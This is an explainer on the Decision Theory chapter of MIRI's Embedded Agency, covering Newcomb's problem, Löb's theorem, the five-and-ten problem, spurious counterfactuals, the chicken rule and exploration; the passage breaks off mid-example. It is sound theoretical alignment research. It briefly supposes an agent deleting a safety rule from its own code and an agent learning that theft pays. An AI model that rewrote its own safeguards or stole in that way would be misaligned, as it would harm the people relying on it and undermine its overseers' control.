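# The "Decision Theory" chapter of Embedded Agency by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant

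## Before the chapter: decision theory for programs that reason about themselves

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between actions, given what it believes and wants. Most of the subject relies on working out what each available action would lead to, then taking the one with the best result. *Decision Theory* (2018), a post by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, deals with a case in which that comparison is hard even to state, because the agent's own choice is part of the world it is modelling. An agent with a good enough model may work out which action it is going to take, and then it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it took a different one.

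The post is the second chapter of *Embedded Agency* (2018), an illustrated sequence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI. Much of the material predates the chapter. Philosophers had argued over related puzzles since 1969, and from 2010 a few people on the web forum LessWrong tried to express the question as computer programs.

### Alexei and Emmy

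The sequence opens with two cartoon figures, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sends it button presses and receives pixels, but he is not part of the game. He can model the whole game, and every other game it might turn out to be, without ever having to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to model. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material as everything around her, and the world may contain other things that work the way she does. Demski and Garrabrant call an agent like Alexei dualistic and one like Emmy embedded.

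Alexei can choose his action in a standard way. The game is a function f that turns each action a into a score, and the best action is the one that maximises f(a). Finding it may take a vast amount of computation, but the meaning of "best" is clear, because it is defined by feeding each action into f and comparing the scores. Emmy has no such function, only an environment that contains her.

The usual example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, a mathematical model of ideal intelligence by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ so that simple worlds count for more. It drops the programs that contradict what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025),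 in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, and they too compare it to a person playing a video game.

No program can run AIXI exactly, so AIXI is missing from its own list of possible worlds. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not on the first one's list, and any guarantee that assumes it is on the list no longer applies. The obvious fix is to have the agent treat its own actions as more data and predict them by the same rules as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter found that if an adversary picks the actions, an agent with this fix can go on mispredicting a world whose only rule is that the reward equals the last action. They do not know whether the agent would ever pick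 such actions itself. Rescaling the agent's probabilities restores learning in deterministic worlds.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

Emmy's world may contain things that predict or resemble her. In 1969, decades before AIXI, the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle about this called Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe it with the usual sums in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. The predictor has already left, and the agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one.

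Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. It weighs each outcome by its probability given the action. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action with the best causal effects. Nothing the agent does can change what is in the opaque box. Whatever probability the agent assigns to the million being there, taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. The CDT agent therefore takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent leaves with $1,000.

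The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a copy of the agent. Two agents who reason identically sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A CDT agent assigns her twin a fixed probability p of cooperating, whatever she does herself. Cooperation is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and defection is worth $1,000 more. She defects, her twin does the same, and they get $1,000 each. An EDT agent cooperates, since her own cooperation would be strong evidence that her twin cooperates too.

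Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that CDT's mistake is to hold p fixed. Neither twin's action causes the other's, but it is logically impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects, and CDT leaves out that constraint. Many decision theorists reject this diagnosis. They hold that defecting against one's own copy is rational because it gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does, and that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays for the choice she foresees, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. That reply is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks a choice should be judged only by what it can still change.

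EDT also has a problem case. In an imaginary world where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless, an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Some philosophers have built versions of EDT under which the agent smokes, but an agent using those versions also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Demski and Garrabrant use the name Newcomblike problems for cases where something in the world predicts, copies or resembles the agent. But an embedded agent poses problems for decision theory even without a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one action, and in an accurate enough description every other action has probability zero. A probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined, so EDT cannot compare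 the actions. CDT requires a causal diagram in which "the agent's action" is a single node that can be disconnected from its causes and set to a chosen value. A full physical description of the program contains many transistors but no such node.

### Some logic

The LessWrong writers wanted a program that makes the comparison by proving theorems about itself. Their work needs a little mathematical logic.

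In logic, "if P then Q", written P → Q, usually means the material conditional, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. Any conditional with a false "if" part is therefore true, and is called vacuously true. Suppose a program returns 5. Then "if it returns 10, it earns nothing" and "if it returns 10, it earns a million" are both true.

The symbol □P means "P is provable" in a chosen formal system, often Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a program can search for proofs by checking candidates in order. A program can also reconstruct its own source code, using a technique called quining, which lets it search for proofs of formal statements about itself.

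Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P. Surprisingly, this means that a reliable system can't prove even that *if* it had a proof of 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 would equal 3. It can vouch for its own proofs in this way only for statements it can already prove. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a primer by Patrick LaVictoire on why the institute's papers kept citing the theorem. LaVictoire's short answer was that it shows, in its simplest form, the circularity that arises when a program has to treat its own future output as one of the facts about the world, which is Emmy's situation.

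### Slepnev's agents

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, described the first of these proof-based agents in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, which was online by August 2010. The setup has a world program, which computes a payoff, and an agent program, which the world program runs as part of that computation. The agent can read the source code of both programs and returns a number that stands for an action. Nothing is random or uncertain. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the world program uses the agent's output once to fill the opaque box and once to compute the payoff.

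The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns A, the world returns U". It then returns the A with the largest U it has found. Here the agent can easily prove from the world's code alone that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so it takes one box.

The agent takes only one of the actions it considers, so nearly all its theorems have a false "if" part and are vacuously true. Slepnev's defense is that only the theorem the agent acts on has to be right, and acting on it makes its "if" part true. If the agent had proved that some other action leads to an unrealistically high payoff, it would have taken that action, and the formal system would have proved a falsehood. This deals with estimates that are too high. An estimate that is too low is harder to catch, because the agent does not take the action and so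 never tests the estimate.

A reader had already given an example in a comment under the post. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and the agent relies on a function that assigns probabilities to logical statements. The function gives 99% to "action 1 leads to 1" and 99% to "action 2 leads to 5", so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first vacuously because the agent didn't take action 1, so the function's probabilities were accurate.

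Slepnev's second agent, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (December 2011), came out of joint work with Vladimir Nesov. The "UDT" of the title is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal to choose what one would have committed to before making any observation. By then Slepnev had seen that an agent searching without a length limit might stumble on a "silly" counterfactual first, act on it, and so make it true. A length limit was no cure, since any particular limit was arbitrary. The new agent consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always knows whether a given program will stop, and uses it to find out whether a statement has a proof of any length. It then proceeds as follows:

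1. If the system proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find for every action a payoff that provably follows from it, and give up if some action has none.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is called the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers dare each other to swerve. Suppose the system proved both that taking one box leads to 42 and that it leads to 1,000,000. These contradict each other, so the system would also prove that the agent does not take one box. Under step 1, the agent would then take one box, making the system wrong. A system that proves only truths therefore assigns each action one payoff, and in Newcomb's problem that payoff is the sensible one. The method requires a device that nobody can build. Slepnev also did not claim to have a good solution for worlds where some action has no provable payoff,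 which often arise in games between players in unequal positions.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which Slepnev posted in March 2012, shows how an agent without these protections can choose the worse action. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing the problem. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. It receives a proof from outside, checks it, and if the proof validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. Slepnev constructs a supplier that gives the agent a proof of "action 1 leads to 5, and any other action leads to at most 5". The proof is valid, so the agent takes action 1. The claim about other actions is vacuously true because the agent doesn't take any of them. Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

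Slepnev worried less about a malicious supplier, which is an artificial device, than about a program finding the spurious proof by accident. Suppose the world has to run a long calculation before it pays out the 10. A genuine proof must work through that calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it and so stays short. A program that looks first at actions likely to have short proofs could then find the spurious one first.

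### Fallenstein's note on the five-and-ten problem

By December 2013, the example was known as the five-and-ten problem. An agent chooses between a $5 and a $10 bill, and if it reasons about itself, it can end up with the $5. In a two-page note written at a MIRI workshop that month, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein asked why this can happen to some proof-based agents and not others.

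Slepnev's agents maximise, so they need an estimate for every action, including those they will not take. Such an agent could prove that taking the 5 yields 5 and that taking the 10 yields 1, and then take the 5, which makes the second claim vacuously true. Another kind of agent accepts any payoff that is "good enough", say at least 7. It takes an action only after proving that if it takes that action, it gets at least 7. Since it then takes the action, the statement it proved can't be vacuously true. If it proved that the 5 yields at least 7 and took the 5, the system would have proved something false. Fallenstein notes that this agent has the same structure as one Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described that year in their work on self-modifying programs.

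Fallenstein thought the problem would also arise outside theory, even though real agents can rarely find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best. The example was a "meliorizer", an agent that abandons its default action only if it proves that another action yields more. This is a much more realistic way to make decisions than proving an optimum. Suppose the default is to take the 10. The agent may prove that taking the 10 yields 1 and taking the 5 yields 5, and switch to the 5. The claim about the 10 is then vacuously true, because the agent does not take the 10. Looking only for a better action therefore doesn't avoid the problem if the agent still has to compare what it does with something it does not do.

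### Publication and purpose

Demski and Garrabrant published the illustrated chapter on 31 October 2018. A full-text version of the sequence followed on 15 November, and a lightly rewritten version appeared on arXiv in February 2019. They substantially updated all versions in August 2020 and last revised the arXiv version that October. The chapter's reading list on MIRI's website includes LaVictoire's primer and the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, but none of Slepnev's posts.

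The sequence's afterword, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), presents the problems as an "intellectual puzzle" and in most cases does not link a problem directly to a particular failure of an AI system. A proof that some program on paper takes the $5 is therefore not a forecast that a real machine will turn down $10. The afterword claims that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of agency, since those concepts do not carry over well from Alexei's situation to Emmy's, and that developers who build powerful systems while still confused in this way would be in a bad position. It does not attempt the long argument that AI safety needs these particular insights. It concedes that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search without understanding any of this, but MIRI hopes that people building AI will not have to rely so heavily on the same method.

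## October 2018: how an agent reasons about its own actions

Ordinary conditional probability is undefined for an action that the agent knows it will not take, as Soares and Fallenstein had pointed out. The probability of outcome o given action a is P(o and a) divided by P(a), which here is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant add that a standard Bayesian agent can hardly avoid this problem. It gives every logical truth probability 1, so if it knows its own source code, it knows its own action. More realistic agents, which have not worked out every logical consequence of what they know, can still have the same problem.

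The chapter's main example is worse than the 0/0 case, where the agent has no number to act on. In the main example, the agent gets a definite but wrong number, and further thought or learning does not correct it.

### Two programs and a proof

The chapter turns the five-and-ten problem into two short programs, an agent A and a universe U, which refer to each other's source code by quining.

- **A** spends a long but limited time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.
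- **U** runs A and returns the same number.

With enough time to search for proofs, A always takes the $5, even though its default is the $10 and it switches only if it finds a proof that the $5 is better.

To see why, let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". Suppose P has a proof.

1. A finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
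2. U copies A, so U returns 5, and the first half of P is true.
3. A did not return 10, so the second half of P has a false "if" part and is vacuously true.
4. Both halves are true, so P is true.

So if P is provable, P is true. These steps rely only on the source code of the two programs, so the formal system can reproduce them and prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves P. A finds that proof and takes the $5. The system can also prove from U's code that if A returns 10, then U returns 10. This does not contradict P, because the two sentences together imply only that A does not return 10, which is true.

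The chapter's wording has a slip at step 3, where it says that a false statement such as "A returns 10" implies everything, including that U returns 5. TurnTrout pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong post that P needs U to return 0 there. The argument is still valid, since a false statement implies both, but the slip remains in the arXiv version and can confuse anyone checking the proof.

A larger gap is that Löb's theorem in its usual form covers proofs of any length, but A stops searching at some point, so P might have a proof that is too long for A to find. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) supplies a version for limited searches. Let p(k) be a statement that depends on a number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows fast enough with k. Suppose the system proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters,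 then p(k) is true. The system then also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. In the five-and-ten problem, p(k) is the sentence P for an agent with search limit f(k). One general proof covers all the agents above the threshold, and applying it to a particular agent adds little more than the characters needed to write down k. An agent with a large enough limit will therefore find a proof of its version of P.

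A's search succeeds, though it is easy to expect otherwise because nothing seems to get the circle started. Critch describes the same mistake about two programs in a prisoner's dilemma that each cooperate only after proving that the other will. With large enough search limits, both programs cooperate, but all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch had seen asked about this got it wrong at first, as did Critch.

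Demski and Garrabrant call A's proof of P a spurious proof. They use "spurious counterfactual" for the wider pattern, which can occur without proofs. Any agent that avoids an action because of a low estimate of its value may never get the feedback that would correct the estimate. In the example, "what if A returned 10?" is also a counterlogical, meaning a counterfactual whose premise is logically impossible, given A's code. Most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover counterlogicals.

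Ian Televan, commenting on the post, saw no fault in this. He argued that the code contains no instruction to maximise anything. It tells the program to return 5 if it can prove a sentence with x greater than y, and 10 otherwise, and the program did that. Demski replied that an agent design is supposed to do well, and that a programmer who had never heard of spurious proofs could write this code by accident. He added that someone had once seriously proposed something like it. Televan is right about the code, but one could defend almost any bug by saying that the program did what its code specified.

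### Why the argument does not also give $10

Two other readers of the post, Jozdien and Eigil Rischel, asked why the proof does not work equally well with 5 and 10 swapped. Let Q be the swapped version of P, "if A returns 10 then U returns 10, and if A returns 5 then U returns 0". If a proof of Q made A return 10, Q would be true, Löb's theorem would give a proof of Q, and A would have to return both 5 and 10.

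The mirrored argument fails at its first step. A proof of P is enough to make A return 5, but A returns 10 only when it has found no proof in favor of the 5, so a proof of Q is not enough. The system would also have to prove that A will find no such proof. After an exchange with a commenter called Gurkenglas, Rischel saw that the obvious way to prove this assumes that the system is consistent, and a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

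Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the $10 the default. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof about what both actions lead to, and takes whichever action is better according to that proof. Its choice depends on its search order. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because U's code is so simple that the sensible proof is very short. But if U is a more convoluted program that provably gives the same results, the spurious proof can be shorter, and the agent then takes the $5, as Slepnev had feared in 2012. Demski told Jozdien that this would be an easy mistake to make, since people who write theorem provers usually think of the proofs as a fixed collection to search through and don't expect the search order to affect which theorems are true.

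The order matters in another way too. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a later forum post, objects that the agent cannot prove "if P is provable, I will take the 5", because it might first find a proof favoring the 10 and stop there. This is a fair objection to an agent that acts on the first proof it finds, but it does not affect the chapter's program A, which keeps searching after a proof that favors the 10. The post also complains that an agent that responds only to proofs for the 5 is rigged to lose, which is close to what Demski and Garrabrant concede.

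Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, had already worked out when an unrigged agent fails. For each action, this agent records the first payoff it can prove, and then it takes the action with the higher payoff. Suppose that for the $10 it checks a payoff of 0 before a payoff of 10, and that it knows this about itself. If it provably takes the 5, then it provably does not take the 10, so "the 10 leads to 0" is vacuously true and therefore provable. The agent finds that proof first, records 0 for the 10 and takes the 5. So if it provably takes the 5, it does take the 5. The agent can prove this conditional because it knows its search order, and by Löb's theorem it then takes the 5. Without that knowledge, it could not complete the argument. If the argument worked without it, the same steps would prove that the agent takes the 10, and the system would contradict itself.

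### A little uncertainty

A common response is that a real machine is never certain of its own action because, even if it knows its source code perfectly, it cannot know its hardware perfectly. MIRI's full text of the chapter gives two reasons why this uncertainty often does not help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still make the whole spurious argument within that 95%. Giving the other action a small probability avoids dividing zero by zero, but the resulting number may be no better.

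The chapter's example is an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would probably do many other harmful things. The expected value of going right is therefore well defined and very low. But it estimates what happens to damaged agents, and gives no information about the right-hand path itself. If the agent always goes left for this reason, it is making a mistake, regardless of how good the right-hand path is.

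Abe Dillon, another commenter on the post, found it absurd to assume that a stray cosmic ray would make the agent insane. If a ray turns one pixel of a photograph white, nobody throws away the camera. His objection to the severity of the damage is reasonable, but even if the damage is mild, the agent is still judging the right-hand path by the rare cases in which its hardware failed.

### Exploration

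A more promising approach is ε-exploration, in which the agent actually takes each action with a small probability ε. If it plays enough similar games, it can learn what each action leads to. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and ignore what it learned when it isn't exploring. For example, the agent could switch to another action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

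*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows why the agent has to take the action and not merely consider it possible. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical sentences by running a kind of betting market, where traders bet on sentences and the prices serve as probabilities. Traders who bet badly lose money and influence. The agent in the paper faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly. Each time, it uses the market to estimate its payoff if it takes the 5 and if it takes the 10.

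Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets accurately on what happens if the agent takes the 5, and bets that the 10 would pay badly. The agent sees the prices and takes the 5. The first bet was right. The second applied only if the agent took the 10, so it is void and the trader gets its stake back. The trader has lost nothing and can repeat this in the next round, and no other trader has enough money to move the prices much. Garrabrant calls this the problem that untaken actions are not observable.

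A reader suggested adding traders who would keep the market's probability of each action above ε. Someone explained in reply that this would not work, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10. Exploration makes the agent do so, and Garrabrant's agent learns to take the 10 all but a small fraction of the time. Another comment was that the inductor could also handle this example if it respected everything already proved, since the payoffs here are easy to prove. The obstacle matters more when an agent has to learn payoffs from experience.

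Exploration can be dangerous because an agent that makes many decisions will eventually explore a disastrous one. In the comments on the chapter, Garrabrant gives the example of an agent that shuts itself off. An agent with a source of randomness could instead simulate worlds in which the randomness made it explore, and learn from those while almost never exploring in the real world. But this works well only if the environment does not also learn from the simulated worlds, an assumption Garrabrant calls "not very embedded".

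An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration, because taking an action at random may have different consequences from taking it reliably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an ε-explorer applying for a job as a security guard, in a world of other ε-explorers. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants someone who would not steal. A random theft might pay well, since the interviewer may not be able to predict it or may see no point in punishing a one-off theft. If the agent learns that stealing is profitable and makes it a habit, the interviewer will see that in the code and turn the agent down.

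Garrabrant's 2017 post has a version with the two bills. The agent gets a little more for taking the 10, but a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor knows no more than the agent does and can't tell when the agent will explore. The prediction is already fixed whenever the agent explores, so taking the 10 always earns slightly more than taking the 5. The agent settles on the 10 and misses the large reward.

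### Infinitesimal randomness

Gurkenglas, commenting on the post, proposed a way to keep the benefit of exploration without the risk. The agent chooses probabilities instead of actions, and it can't give any action probability 0. The smallest allowed probability, ε, is now an infinitesimal, a number greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number, so an event with that probability never happens. The agent looks for a proof of how its expected payoff depends on its probabilities. Suppose it found a proof of the spurious claim that the 5 is worth 5 and the 10 is worth 0. It would take the 5 with probability 1 − ε and the 10 with probability ε. Its expected payoff would be 5 − 5ε if the claim were true, but it is really 5 + 5ε. Acting on the claim would make the claim false, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

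Garrabrant replied that this gives the agent more than uncertainty. It gives the agent a private source of randomness and a promise that the randomness affects nothing else in the world, which amounts to giving it the right counterfactuals in advance. To show how the promise can fail, Garrabrant added a twin with the same source code that faces the same choice, and a checker that pays both of them 0 if they choose differently. Let p be the agent's probability of taking the 10. The agent can prove that the twin does whatever the agent does, which makes the expected payoff 5 + 5p. By Löb's theorem it can also prove that the twin takes the 5, which makes the expected payoff 5 − 5p. Gurkenglas had not said what the agent should do with two conflicting proofs. If it falls back on the 5, so does the twin, which supplies the step that the proof by Löb's theorem needs.

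Gurkenglas answered that the twins have separate random bits, so neither can prove that they will match. They match with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε², and their expected payoff is (1 − ε)² × 10 + ε² × 5, which is close to 10 when ε is small. This calculation applies only if both twins already lean toward the 10. If each could prove that the other leans toward the 5, leaning toward the 5 would be the better choice, so it isn't clear that the reply breaks Garrabrant's loop.

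### The chicken rule and the best provable payoff

The chicken rule is the counterpart of exploration for agents that work with proofs, and Slepnev's 2011 agent already followed it. Under this rule, an agent that proves it will not take the $10 takes the $10 at once, which blocks the spurious proof about the $10.

A commenter called Shmi could not see how a program could act against its own algorithm, arguing that an agent has nothing left to decide once it examines its code and sees that it takes the $10. Vladimir Nesov, who devised the rule, replied under the post that an algorithm can respond to a prediction about itself in any way its author likes. If it is written to do the opposite of a given prediction, an accurate predictor will never make that prediction, so the agent never has to act against a correct prediction or break its own rules.

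Benson-Tilsen lists several drawbacks of the rule. The agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code, and the rule is hard to extend to probabilities. Garrabrant added in the comments that the rule assumes a system that draws every logical consequence. A theorem prover that misses some consequences might fail to prove "I take the 5" but prove "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and so complete the loop.

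Slepnev found a rule without an explicit chicken step. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, written as cousin_it (2017), Slepnev describes an agent that collects every provable statement of the form "this action leads to this outcome" and takes the action with the best outcome on the list. *From halting oracles to modal logic* presents the simplest case as a program that first checks whether any action provably leads to 10.

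This gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. The agent can prove from U's code that taking the $10 leads to 10, and no payoff is higher, so a spurious proof that the $10 leads to 0 has no effect. A spurious proof that the $5 leads to 10 can't make the agent take the $5 either, because acting on that proof would make its conclusion false. Fallenstein noted in a comment that the agent may still prove spurious statements about the $5 when it takes the $10, but these are harmless because it already has the best outcome.

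Demski commented that the chicken rule is still present implicitly. If the agent could prove that it will not take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome imaginable, and would want to take it. In a related result, Benson-Tilsen proved that the agent that keeps the first payoff it can prove for each action is guaranteed to find the best action only if it starts every search from the highest possible payoff. Benson-Tilsen describes this search order as another way of playing chicken. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that agents of both kinds should do as well as possible on a broad class of problems if their formal system is strong enough.

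These results hold only if the agent can prove the payoffs and has unlimited access to proofs. In a comment on the chapter, a reader called rmoehn suggested a time-limited version that would return the action with the highest payoff proved so far. This works if the search runs long enough to find the genuine proof about the $10, but rmoehn saw that the program would have difficulty proving beforehand that it will find a useful proof in time. Demski called the highest-payoff rule "a pretty good tool" for proof-based agents, but noted that it fails in a later puzzle called Troll Bridge.

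Changing the logic is another option. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two logics that avoid Löb's theorem.

### The view from outside

Anyone reading about the five-and-ten problem can see that taking the $10 would have led to $10. Demski and Garrabrant think this is easy because the reader stands outside the problem. They described the choice before supplying an agent, and if that agent does badly, the reader can imagine replacing it with another. This setup already divides the situation into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole in it. Making that division is most of the work, and an embedded agent doesn't start with it already made.

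A programmer can build the division in. Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent could ask what payoff U would give any program that took a given action, instead of what follows if the agent itself takes it, and would then get the payoffs right. But he wanted to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction, and this change takes that ability out of the comparison. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes a repair of the chapter's program, and a reply there similarly argues that the repair works for the two bills but is basically CDT, so it may fail on other problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve.

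Dillon objected that the division has to exist somewhere. A processor has a definite number of pins and a person has a definite number of motor neurons, and those are what the agent controls. Another commenter, dxu, answered that no piece of matter is labeled as an input or an output in physics. The labels are a useful abstraction, but they fail when something damages the hardware or another agent inspects it. Dillon's boundary is good enough for a choice between two bills. It is less helpful when the world contains a copy of the agent, because knowing which pins the agent controls doesn't tell us whether it should reason as though it were choosing for the copy too.

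Demski and Garrabrant allow that there may be no "correct" counterfactuals and that people invent them. They do not expect future machines to get into trouble by inferring their own actions. They are puzzled that intelligent agents evidently do something to compare their options, but nobody can yet say what, even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum of money.

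Konstantin Surkov asked on MIRI's blog why this is a puzzle, since people reason about themselves and take the $10 without difficulty. In a reply copied under the LessWrong post, Demski said that people can have absurd counterfactuals too. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might think, "I would have to be blind to take the $5." This thought is harmless because it counts against an action they were right to reject. The formal agent has an equally absurd thought about taking the $10, so it takes the $5 instead.

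Another commenter, Davidmanheim, suggested that people manage because they reason with a simplified model of themselves, built from their own experience and other people's. Televan reported something similar from introspection. When comparing two actions, Televan ignores the fact that a utility maximiser would never choose the worse one, and so never runs into the contradiction. Demski thought many people would share that intuition, and said the problem was to spell out what an agent should be "selectively blind" to in order to get good results reliably.

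## October 2018: predictors, copies and updateless choice

The five-and-ten problem involves only one agent. Newcomblike problems are harder because the world contains several things that more or less resemble the agent. Demski and Garrabrant ask what Emmy should do if there are two of her, with the same source code and experiences. She could think of herself as controlling one robot or both, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself.

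### Copies and near-copies

One idea in the chapter is that an agent has complete, non-causal "logical control" over its exact copies. This control follows from the logical constraint that Soares and Fallenstein say CDT leaves out. An agent that respects this constraint cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

For agents that are only similar, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that control should drop off sharply as the "logical correlation" between them decreases. They ask how this would work but give no rule for measuring that correlation. Counting shared lines of code would not work, since two programs that differ in one line may behave identically everywhere or differ in exactly the case that matters. Statistical correlation isn't enough either, since in the smoking lesion case smoking is correlated with cancer but giving it up does not prevent cancer.

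Garrabrant gives an example of partial control in a comment on the LessWrong post. An agent plays matching pennies against Omega, the usual name in these puzzles for an extremely good predictor. Each picks heads or tails, and the agent wins if the picks match. Omega can foresee the probability that the agent will pick heads, but not the pick itself. It picks heads if that probability is below one half, and tails otherwise. An agent that treats Omega's pick as fixed will pick one side with certainty and always lose. It does best by picking each side with probability one half. The agent therefore controls Omega's pick through its probability, but not through the side it actually picks. To see this, the agent needs the missing rule, a way to work out whether and how it controls a prediction.

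Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. Neal says it is rational to take both boxes if the predictor goes by categories, for example by knowing that philosophy graduate students usually take both. Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy is possible only if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation would be conscious, the participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. Taking one box costs her $1,000 if she is real, and earns the real person $1,000,000 if she is simulated. At even odds that is an average gain of $499,500, so even CDT recommends one box, provided that the simulated participant cares about the real one. Neal concludes that CDT is right in both cases.

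The predictor who uses categories is also a hard case for logical control. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, and they assume a predictor with an accurate model of the agent. Neal asks what their theory recommends when the predictor lacks such a model and knows only what similar people did in the past. If it recommends taking both boxes, its followers usually leave with $1,000, just as CDT's do. If it recommends taking one box, the agent has to imagine that past participants would have chosen differently if it had, which Neal finds extravagant. A rule for how to treat near-copies would determine which choice the theory recommends.

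### A predictor that announces its prediction

ε-exploration works by limiting what an agent knows about its own next action. A predictor can undo this by telling the agent what it is going to do. It then matters how the agent responds to the things it might hear.

Suppose the agent always does the opposite of what the predictor announces. Then no announcement can come true, so the predictor must either be inaccurate or keep its prediction to itself. If instead, in some situation, the agent would do whatever the predictor announced, several announcements could come true, and the predictor could steer the agent by choosing among them. But the agent chooses how it would respond to each announcement, and those responses determine which announcements can come true. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the agent can choose its responses to its own advantage.

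A version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent shows how this works. Seeing whether the million is there amounts to hearing the prediction. The agent has four possible patterns of response:

| What the agent does | Predictions that can come true | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box whatever it sees | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes whatever it sees | Both boxes | $1,000 |
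| Takes one box if it sees the million, both if it doesn't | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000, as the predictor prefers |
| Takes both boxes if it sees the million, one if it doesn't | Neither | None, since an accurate predictor can't run the game |

Neal considers the game "not entirely coherent" because of the last two patterns. An agent that could choose its pattern in advance would choose the first. Once the agent can see the million, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, and Neal reports that supporters of both EDT and CDT widely recommend it. But if the predictor is accurate, an agent that always takes both boxes never sees the million.

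The first pattern includes the strange instruction to take only the empty box if the million is missing. An agent with this pattern never has to follow that instruction, but it gets the million partly because it would follow it.

### The card game

That instruction is about something the agent will not see. The chapter uses the term "observation counterfactual" for the question of what would have happened if the agent had observed something else. It gives an example in which nobody announces a prediction.

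Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High.

Bob does best by stating his true belief. If he believes the card is High with probability q and states p, his expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. Alice just wants his estimate to be as low as possible. They play only once. Bob is in the next room and can't read her face, but he is good at working out how she makes decisions.

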